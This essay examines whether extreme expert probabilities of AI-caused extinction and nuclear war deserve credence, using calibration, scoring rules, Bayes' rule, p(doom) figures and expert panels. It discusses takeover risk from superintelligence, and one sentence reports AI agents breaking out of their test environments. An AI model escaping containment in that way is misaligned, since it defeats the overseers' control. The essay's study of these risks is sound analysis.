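# Judging the credibility of extreme expert probabilities for unprecedented catastrophes

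## What does a probability mean for a catastrophe that has never happened?

Artificial intelligence has never caused human extinction, and no nuclear war has killed a large share of humanity, but researchers and forecasters still assign probabilities to such catastrophes. For extinction caused by AI, their estimates range from near certainty to less than one in a thousand. The informal term p(doom) means a person's probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster, though the exact disaster varies from speaker to speaker. Extreme probabilities, meaning those above 90% or below 1%, are the strongest claims, and nobody who states one has a record of past successes or failures at predicting that event.

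### Frequencies and degrees of belief

A probability can be a frequency. In 2013 Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. *On Individual Risk*, by the statistician Philip Dawid (2018), traces the figure to a genetic testing company, whose website gave risks of up to 87% by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Such a figure describes a group. It is the share of people with the mutation who develop the disease.

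Counting past outcomes cannot give a probability for an event that is the only one of its kind. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and Alan Hájek illustrates it with a coin in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). If someone tosses a coin exactly once, its frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however fair or biased the coin is. Richard von Mises, who built a theory of probability on endless runs of trials, accepted that on his theory the phrase "probability of death" had no meaning when it referred to a single person. Human extinction is a single case because it can happen at most once. Dawid allows that people may grasp a probability better by imagining history running a thousand times and counting the runs in which humanity dies out, but nobody can work out the probability this way because nobody can observe the other runs.

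A probability can also be a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim. The traditional way to measure a credence is by betting. If someone regards 20 pence as the fair price for a ticket that pays one pound should an event occur, and would buy or sell at that price, their credence in the event is 20%. This works for unique events as well as repeated ones. For example, President Obama was stating a credence when he put the odds that Osama bin Laden was in the compound American troops raided in 2011 at 55 to 45. Nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end, so the usual solution is to ask what price a person regards as fair, whether or not any bet takes place.

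Some philosophers hold that single events also have objective chances, in the way that a lump of arsenic has a tendency to kill. Dawid finds little guidance on how to assess such a chance except by using frequencies in a group, which doesn't help with an unprecedented catastrophe. An expert's probability of extinction is therefore a credence, even if the expert takes it to be an estimate of an objective chance.

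A person's credences in an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Suppose someone gives 30% to an event and 80% to its not happening. They would pay 30 pence for a ticket worth one pound if the event happens, and 80 pence for a ticket worth one pound if it doesn't. Whatever happened, they would get back one pound and lose ten pence. But consistency is a weak requirement. Hájek points out that a person could give a probability of 0.999 to the claim that a certain sentence rules the universe without breaking any rule of probability. A forecaster at 99% and another at 0.1% can both be consistent, so anyone choosing between them needs another criterion.

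### The reference class problem

The natural way to estimate a probability is from past frequencies. To estimate the chance that a driver will have an accident next year, for example, an insurer checks how often similar drivers had one. The comparison group is called the reference class, and the frequency within it is the base rate. Suppose that 5% of drivers in her city have an accident in a given year, and 6% of drivers her age do. She belongs to both groups, and the data don't determine which figure to use for her. The insurer can narrow the class to drivers of her age, in her city, with her model of car. Those drivers are more like her, but there are fewer of them, and if the insurer keeps narrowing the class, she will eventually be its only member.

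Choosing a reference class is only a mild difficulty in car insurance. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of accident risk might vary by about 20% with the choice of data, which an insurer can tolerate. The candidate classes for extinction caused by AI, however, hardly resemble one another. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and they conclude that the event has no reference class.

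They concede that this is a matter of degree. They quote Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for long studies of political forecasting, who argues that a Greek exit from the eurozone looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to familiar classes, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and denies that the reference class problem is really a problem. On his account, every probability depends on somebody's choice of what to attend to, and we should simply pick a method we expect to be reliable for the events we care about. This advice is sound for rain and for drivers, but it is much harder to follow for extinction because there are no past cases on which to test a method. The choice of comparison then rests on judgment, and two careful people can start from very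 different base rates without either making an arithmetic mistake.

### Calibration and scoring rules

With enough events, one can still check a person's credences against what happened. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. The meteorologist Glenn Brier reported an early check of this kind in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In a series of 85 forecasts from his tests, it rained only about half the time when the stated chance of rain was 80% or more.

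A forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilled. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on the theory of forecasting, gives an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 50% every day, while another says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

A scoring rule picks up the difference. It is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. Write p for the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common rules are then:

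- Brier score = (p − y)²
- Logarithmic score = ln(p) if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) if it does not

The Brier score runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). In the rain example, the forecaster who always says 50% has an average Brier score of 0.25, and the one who is always right scores 0. Brier's original version added the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. The logarithmic score is 0 at best and has no lower limit. Many authors reverse its sign so that lower is better, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) do in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Of the two best-known public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

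Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters who want the best expected score should state what they actually believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If a person's true credence is q and the person announces p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and this is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 60% and says so expects a score of 0.24. If the same person announces 99% for effect, the expected score rises to about 0.39. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat the system by putting down only zeros and ones would soon find that he was fooling nobody but himself.

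Now take an event that fails to happen, and several people who had given it different probabilities.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.9998 | −9.21 |
| 99% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | −0.01 |

The person who said 99% does far worse than the person who said 60% under either rule. Going from 99% to 99.99% adds only about 0.02 to the Brier penalty, while it doubles the logarithmic penalty. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong, or who says 0% about something that then happens, gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset. The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal for extreme probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel also note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

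If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. A forecaster who gave extinction a very high probability by a certain date could therefore get a bad score if that date passes, but one who gave it a very low probability will never get a bad score for being wrong.

### What a single outcome can show

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. The event either happens or does not, so the observed frequency is 100% or 0%, and every forecast in between will differ from it. A forecaster who says 90% expects the event not to happen one time in ten, so the forecaster may be well calibrated even if it does not happen.

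One forecaster, writing later for the Center for Politics, recalled giving Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning the 2016 American presidential election, which Donald Trump won. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 98% each time will still be wrong in about one election in fifty, and has about an 18% chance of being wrong at least once in ten independent elections. With one election every four years, evidence builds up slowly. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) state their conclusion in their title, *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. Forecasts of rare events need far more cases. Höltgen treats calibration as a property of sets of predictions, but accepts that a good record gives some reason to trust the next number. He also thinks it too much to hope for calibration from someone who makes only a few predictions, all about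 grave events.

A single outcome is still evidence, though, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability of a claim with the probability of its opposite: 75% is odds of 3 to 1. In this form the rule reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, under which the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is P(H and E) / P(E). Dividing this expression for one hypothesis by the same expression for its rival cancels P(E).

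Suppose that A gave an event 90%, that B gave it 10%, and that it did not happen. If A's number was right, the chance of this outcome was 10%. If B's was right, it was 90%. The likelihood ratio is nine to one in favour of B. An observer who had trusted the two equally should now hold odds of 9 to 1 that B had the better number. An observer who had begun at 20 to 1 in favour of A, perhaps because A had studied the subject for years, should come down to 20 to 9 and would still side with A. The evidence has the same weight in both cases, and only the starting points differ. (The logarithmic score measures exactly this weight. B's score minus A's is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, which is ln 9.)

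The fact that a catastrophe has not happened can be strong evidence against a very high probability, but it barely helps to choose between two very low ones. If A had said 99.9% and B 10%, the non-event would favour B by 900 to 1. If they had said 60% and 40%, it would favour B by only 1.5 to 1. If they had said 1% and 0.1%, it would favour B by about 1.01 to 1, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

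### Why the extremes are special

Near 0% or 100%, a small change in probability requires much stronger evidence than a similar change near 50%. Going from 50% to 52% and going from 98% to 99.9% are both increases of about two percentage points. In odds, the first is an increase from 1:1 to about 1.08:1, and the second is an increase from 49:1 to 999:1. By Bayes' rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.08 justifies the first increase. The second requires a ratio of about 20, which means the evidence must be about 20 times as probable if the event is going to happen as if it is not.

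A piece of evidence that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds that the claim is true. Starting from even odds, a person needs between five and six independent pieces of such evidence to reach 98%, and about ten to reach 99.9%. Ten arguments that all rely on one assumption are not independent, so they do not count as ten pieces.

The same arithmetic applies to low probabilities. Moving from 2% to 0.1% changes the odds from 49 to 1 against to 999 to 1 against, which requires as much evidence as moving from 98% to 99.9%. If one person puts the chance of extinction at 99% and another at 0.1%, their odds differ by a factor of almost 99,000.

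## What probabilities do experts give for human extinction from AI?

Published estimates are spread even more widely than that. In September, Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put his p(doom) at 99.99%. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put his below 0.01%. The odds differ by a factor of about 100 million. Neither estimate came with a deadline, and Scribner notes that some people count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control as doom, as well as extinction.

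### Near certainty

The best-known case for near certainty comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95%. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, would almost certainly end human life if it were built with today's methods.

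Soares gave a second number in October 2026, when a podcast host asked whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years. He replied, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He has not paid into his 401(k) for about a decade. But he also said that he doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, and Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) celebrated "still being alive and fighting" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the book's first anniversary.

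The two numbers are compatible. Leaving aside other ways in which AI might kill everyone,

P(extinction by a date) = P(someone builds superintelligence by then) × P(extinction by then, if someone does)

If the chance of extinction given superintelligence is 95%, Soares's overall estimate of 50% implies a chance of about 53% that someone builds superintelligence within the decade. Only the 95% is an extreme probability. It is also harder to test, because ten years without superintelligence would be evidence against the 50% but not the 95%.

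Yampolskiy's estimate has varied between 99.9% and 99.999999%. Moving from the first figure to the second would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. A few other people have given estimates above 90%, including the physicist Max Tegmark in 2025 and Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI research group EleutherAI, in 2024.

### Near zero

Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported in October that LeCun still isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the headline referred to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, which he blames on bad engineering. According to Scribner, he has also called p(doom) a wild guess, but said doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which gives a number only to readers who already have one for nuclear war.

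LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul the same month. 박 (2026) reports two of his reasons in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*: current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, and AI improves gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. The second reason could support a low probability for 2050 or 2100 if it is right, but the first can't because it concerns the systems of 2026.

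Other sceptics give no number. The machine learning researcher Michael I. Jordan told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill us all. He expects that improvements requiring new ideas will still come from humans, which would block the runaway self-improvement that many extinction scenarios rely on. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day. But he complains in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that nobody has convincingly explained how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to harm people to killing all of them. His title gives 2030 as the date, so someone could agree with him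 about 2030 and still hold a p(doom) of several per cent for the century.

All of these remarks express low probabilities, but it is unclear whether the speakers mean 1% or one in a million. Few people at this end give numbers, and some of those numbers are very low. The investor Marc Andreessen said 0% in 2024, a probability that no evidence could raise under Bayes' rule. The software engineer Grady Booch compared the chance to that of all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner and suffocating him. Taken literally, that is a probability with more than 10²⁶ zeros after the decimal point, though he almost certainly didn't mean it as a forecast.

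### Ten per cent within a decade

The estimate that reached the most people fell between the extremes. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI act as its designers intend) at Anthropic, backed him. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," Hubinger wrote, adding that the company did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. The post had 37.2 million views by the time Marcus reproduced it.

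Hubinger's sentence is more precise than most statements of this kind because it gives an event (AI kills all humans), a deadline (about September 2036) and a lower bound. Reports of it lost some of that precision. Shendruk reported it as a chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, which was Coxon's date, not Hubinger's. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, 10% by 2036 would be a little over 4% by the end of 2030. 凤凰网科技's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese news report, credited the figure to Coxon. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than" and presented the risk as conditional on a lack of proper safeguards, a condition that isn't in the post.

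Much of the reaction was to giving a number at all. Shendruk called it "a hunch with a percent sign". In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Gold (2026) argued that most people who hear 10% from an alignment lead will assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting such an event. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) suspected that people exchange these numbers partly as small talk and partly to get attention. The critics are right that nobody measured the 10%. It is a credence, and Hubinger presented it as one by writing "I personally think". But the same objection applies to anyone who tells the public not to worry, because that advice also depends on a credence, which the speaker has left vague.

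Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, was asked about the figure on the BBC's *Newsnight* the next day. Harford quotes him as calling 10% "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Hinton did say, though, that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. He also said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, but now thought it might come in ten or less.

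In October, Hinton put the probability of extinction over the coming decades at 10% to 20%, according to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with *The Guardian*. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had complained that the number wasn't based on science or research. Hinton answered that he wasn't predicting anything. He said he wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. On that account, the choice between 10% and 20% matters little, though he does mean to rule out 1%. In 2024 he said that his own impression was above 50%, and that he lowered it to 10–20% after allowing for the views of others.

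Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is often quoted at 25%, but that figure is for a broader range of catastrophes than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his estimate of a 10–25% chance of things going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That range includes outcomes that leave most people alive, so his figure for extinction alone must be lower, though he has not said by how much. Amodei does take extinction seriously, and signed a 2023 statement that ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

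Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave separate probabilities for different outcomes in 2023. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but gave only about 20% each to an AI takeover and to AI killing most or all people. Newspapers reported the 50% as his chance of "doom". Others give ranges so wide that they amount to declining to answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said 5–50% in October 2026, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike said 10–90% in 2023.

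### The expert panel of 2026

People who volunteer a number in public may be unusual. Panels instead ask a whole group the same question about a fixed event and fixed dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on the panel's ninth wave, which surveyed AI experts, members of the general public and superforecasters (generalists selected for their accuracy on short-run questions) from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

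"Expert" has a broad meaning here. Fewer than a quarter of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were computer scientists (63). The others were 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

The ninth wave asked about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. With a world population above eight billion, that means more than 800 million deaths. Forecasters answered for the world as they expect it to go, and then for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert, the one in the middle when all the answers are put in order, gave these probabilities:

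| Assumed progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimated risk for 2050 and 2100 is five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress, and for 2030 it is about twelve times as high. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is partly because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as many as 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

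The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts this risk at 15% by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of it to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is roughly 30%.

The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public said 35%. The experts' figure was only 2% for an event with more than 800 million deaths by the same deadline.

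A second expert study shows how easily readers can confuse such events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm from "dangerous AI capabilities" between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. That is about 70 times the LEAP figure for 2030, but the study counted any event that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so a financial disaster with no deaths would qualify.

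### Surveys of AI researchers

The most recent large survey of AI researchers to ask about extinction dates from 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at the leading AI conferences, and 2,778 answered, a response rate of about 15%. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to this question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. For another version of the question, limited to the next 100 years, the median was also 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

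Because 85% of the researchers invited didn't reply, the results could be biased in either direction. People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in such a survey, but people who think the question is silly may also want to say so. The results also vary with the wording. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The survey is also three years old, so it records what researchers thought before AI agents could do a day's programming or prove major theorems, and some of them may have changed their minds since.

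*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also shows how self-selection can affect survey estimates. Its researchers put an adapted version of the question to the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the median for AI researchers. The study's researchers attribute the gap partly to who chose to attend and partly to changes in the question, including an added remark that AI development continues unimpeded.

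The survey's 5% and LEAP's 5% by 2100 cover different outcomes. The survey counts a future in which everyone survives under the permanent control of machines. LEAP excludes that future but counts a catastrophe that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to recover, which the survey does not count.

### The figures on a common footing

The same belief can yield quite different probabilities depending on the conditions attached. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", based partly on a 50% chance that AI reaches human level within a decade. If all of the danger comes from scenarios in which it does, his probability of catastrophe given human-level AI within a decade is 40%.

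Hubinger's "greater than 10%" and the panel's 10% under rapid progress are not directly comparable, because the panel's figure is for the death of 10% of humanity, has a deadline 64 years later, and is conditional on rapid progress. A common measure is the unconditional probability that AI kills everyone by about 2036. Soares and Hubinger were already speaking in roughly those terms. For the panel, spreading the rise from 0.3% in 2030 to 2% in 2050 evenly over the years gives about an 0.8% probability that 10% of humanity dies by 2036. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction by 2050 a little over a fifth of the probability of that lesser event. Applying the same ratio here lowers the panel's figure to about 0.2%.

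| Source | Extinction from AI by about 2036 | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | more than 50% | better than even |
| Hubinger | more than 10% | shorter than 9 to 1 against |
| Median LEAP expert (estimated) | about 0.2% | about 500 to 1 against |

On this basis, the disagreement is larger than it first appeared. Hubinger's odds are at least 55 times the panel's, and Soares's are about 500 times the panel's. The panel estimate is rough, however. If we assume instead that progress is certain to be rapid and that any AI catastrophe on the panel's scale kills everyone, the panel's figure rises to about 2.2%, and the ratios fall to about 5 and 45. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress and whether a catastrophe would spare anyone could therefore explain much of the gap between Hubinger and the median expert, but not all of the gap between that expert and Soares.

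Some of the high estimates are closer together when they assume superintelligence. Yudkowsky's figure is then above 95%. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, gave 50% on that condition in October 2026. Hubinger gave no conditional figure, but if the chance of superintelligence within a decade is 53%, as Soares's numbers imply, his "more than 10%" becomes more than 19%. The odds at Yudkowsky's 95% are 171 times the odds at Hubinger's original 10%, but about 80 times the odds at 19%, so assuming superintelligence roughly halves the ratio between them.

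Differences in definition explain almost none of the disagreement among the low estimates. The panel's 5% by 2100 corresponds to a little over 1% for extinction, if the tournament's ratio for that year (3% to 12%) holds. LeCun's 2024 figure was 0.01% or less, more than a hundred times lower. He too was estimating the end of humanity, and because he set no deadline, his figure also covers the years after 2100.

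## What did experts predict about nuclear war, and how sure were they?

Nuclear war is the closest historical comparison for these estimates. The distinguished people who declared after 1945 that it was coming also had no past cases to count, because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. Many of their deadlines have passed. In *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist John Mueller (2010) collected dozens of their statements to support his view that people have worried far too much about nuclear weapons. The collection needs careful handling because many of these statements circulate second-hand, and people who repeat them often drop a date or a condition.

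### Five famous forecasts

In 1960 C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist, made the most quoted forecast, which later accounts report differently. Mueller (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, writes that Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. Mueller's earlier book includes a condition: a bomb would go off "within, at the most, ten years" if the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union continued and accelerated. The economist Thomas Schelling (2005), in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, recalled Snow's forecast as a "mathematical certainty" of thermonuclear war within the decade unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their armaments. In summarising the argument, Peter Levine, a colleague of Schelling's, gave the condition as complete and immediate disarmament.

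The predicted event grew from one explosion to a thermonuclear war, and the condition attached to it ranged from none to total disarmament. Snow was wrong on almost any reading. Nobody used a nuclear weapon between his forecast and 1970, and although the superpowers banned most nuclear tests in 1963, Mueller notes that the agreements of those years did not reduce either side's nuclear capacity "in the slightest". Snow's only defence would be that the test ban slowed the arms race enough that his condition was not met. Schelling remembered that nobody at the time seemed to find the forecast extravagant.

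Albert Einstein's best-known sentence on nuclear war comes from a 1945 *Atlantic Monthly* article: "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable." Mueller quotes it as an example of atomic scientists speaking with a certainty they would never have used about the physical world. In the full article, reprinted in a newspaper as *Control of Atomic Bomb*, Einstein went on to explain that he was not saying when war would come, only that it was "sure to come", and that this had been so before the bomb. He expected humanity to survive. Perhaps two-thirds of people might die, he thought, but enough thinking people and enough books would remain to restore civilisation. To prevent war, he proposed a world government to which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would hand over all their military strength.

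The broadcaster Raymond Swing ghost-wrote that article, according to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, but a private letter from the same autumn shows that Einstein himself was certain of war. In it, Einstein (1945) wrote that clinging to the sovereignty of the major states made an arms race inevitable, and that this "in turn, makes future wars inevitable". He still expected war after considering deterrence, adding that fear of such wars acts both as a deterrent and as a motive for striking first.

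In a 1951 passage that Mueller quotes, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that by the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would have happened: human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed into barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government would rule the world with a monopoly of all the major weapons. None had happened by 2000. Russell did not say how likely each one was. If he gave 95% to the three together and thought them equally likely, his probability of one of the two catastrophes was about 63%. If he thought world government was much more likely than the other two, it could have been well below half.

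The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made several forecasts around 1960. In one that Mueller's book quotes, he had "a firm belief" that the world would not reach the year 2000, and maybe not even 1965, without a cataclysm, unless people gave "more serious and sober thought" to strategy. In another, he called it "most unlikely" that humanity would get through several decades of unrestrained arms racing. The British politician John Strachey (1961), in *The British Attitude to Deterrence*, quotes a third, from the journal *Daedalus*, that without a "major change in the present world situation", "we may expect to get into a war anyway". Kahn's confidence and his conditions vary between these forecasts. It is hard to say whether anyone met the conditions. Governments and universities did a great deal of serious thinking about nuclear strategy after 1960, much of it with Kahn's help, and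 he might have claimed that this was enough.

In *2011 Prospects for Humanity*, Boyle describes visiting his former teacher Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the modern study of international relations, at home on 10 November 1979. After an hour's conversation, Boyle asked what he thought about the future. Morgenthau said he was extremely pessimistic. He thought the world was moving "ineluctably towards a third world war" and did not believe anything could be done to prevent it. He gave no date, but said he did not expect to live to see the war and was afraid that Boyle, then in his twenties, might. Morgenthau was seriously ill and died the following July. Mueller's 2018 article says that Morgenthau "assured us" in 1979 that nothing could prevent a strategic nuclear war, but he was speaking only to Boyle.

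A private remark may be better evidence of belief than a speech, because the speaker has no public audience to alarm. But the only record of Morgenthau's words is one listener's account, and that listener was himself warning of a third world war when he published it.

### Experts who expected peace

Other well-informed people thought the bomb would keep the peace. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in 1955 that "it may well be" that the world would reach a stage where "safety will be the sturdy child of terror". Mueller reports this as a prediction and leaves out "it may well be", which makes Churchill's reassuring forecast sound more confident, just as retelling did with Snow's alarming one.

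The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in 1945 by scientists worried about the bomb, uses a clock on its cover to represent its view of how close the world is to disaster. In 1960, the year of Snow's forecast, it moved the hands from two minutes to midnight back to seven. The clock gives no probability, so nobody can score it as a forecast. But the change shows that some people who knew the weapons well, and had every reason to warn of disaster, thought the danger was falling when Snow declared disaster certain.

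Some forecasts on this side were as extreme as Snow's. In 1983 the political scientists Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz called the probability of war between America and Russia "practically nil", because of the two sides' military deployments and the fear that any fighting would escalate to general nuclear war. Mueller quoted them in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* in 1988. He also argued that a war among developed countries on the scale of the Second World War was "so improbable as to be obsolescent", but he thought nuclear weapons had little to do with it. In his view, other factors would have been enough to prevent such a war: the memory of 1945, both superpowers' satisfaction with what they had won, a Soviet ideology that favoured revolution over invasion, and the fear that even a conventional conflict would grow.

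Mueller agrees with Art and Waltz about the probability but would disagree with them about what might change it. If both superpowers had scrapped their nuclear weapons, Art and Waltz would have had to raise their estimate, and Mueller would not. The two explanations cannot both be right as stated, so at least one of these very low estimates rested on a mistaken argument, even though no war came. It is also unclear how low the estimates were, because "practically nil", like many sceptical remarks about AI, has no number attached.

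In *How Dangerous?* (2020), the historian Francis Gavin found similar confidence among scholars of nuclear strategy. More than one prominent scholar told him that the field already knew all it needed to about how deterrence works. Gavin disagrees. He points out that historians still cannot agree on what caused the First World War, despite millions of pages of documents, and he thinks it is much harder to explain why a thermonuclear war did not happen.

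### What American officials expected

Officials with access to secret intelligence had a mixed record as well. Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013) summarises a study of American Cold War forecasting by the historian Matthew Connelly and nine student co-authors. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American intelligence tried to work out the "moment of maximum danger", when Soviet leaders would feel strong enough to launch a surprise attack. Many strategists thought communist ideology made such an attack almost inevitable.

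The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 and China's entry that November both surprised the Central Intelligence Agency. Alarmed officials then expected the moment of maximum danger to come much sooner. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, put it only eight months away, and he and others talked of attacking the Soviet Union first. Soviet archives later showed that Moscow had never planned a surprise attack on the United States. Soviet planners had assumed that the Americans would be the aggressors.

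Money also influenced the forecasts, because a forecaster whose budget depends on a threat has a reason to find one, whether or not it is real. In 1960 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, won responsibility for the national plan for nuclear war. It then used computer simulations to find weaknesses in the Navy's aircraft carriers and missile submarines, which strengthened the case for buying more bombers.

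But when officials in the Kennedy years played out a crisis over Berlin, they realised they would not be willing to fight for the city, given the damage the Soviets could do. "It's very hard to get a war started," one of them wrote. Connelly and his co-authors think that imagining future wars helped to keep the peace, which raises the separate question of whether the warnings prevented the wars that experts predicted.

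### Percentages for nuclear terrorism

None of the Cold War forecasters above gave a percentage. Numerical forecasts became more common after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when attention moved to terrorists. In 2004 Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, judged it "more likely than not" that terrorists would attack America with a nuclear weapon within ten years if the world stayed on "the current path". Mueller points out that in 1995 Allison had written that, without a determined programme of action, there was every reason to expect nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade.

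He also unfairly criticizes Allison for repeating the 2004 judgment two years later without shortening the ten years. Someone who puts the risk at a steady 7% a year should say "more likely than not within ten years" every year, because that risk compounds to about 52% over ten years. It would be fair to object that each year without an attack was slight evidence for a lower annual figure.

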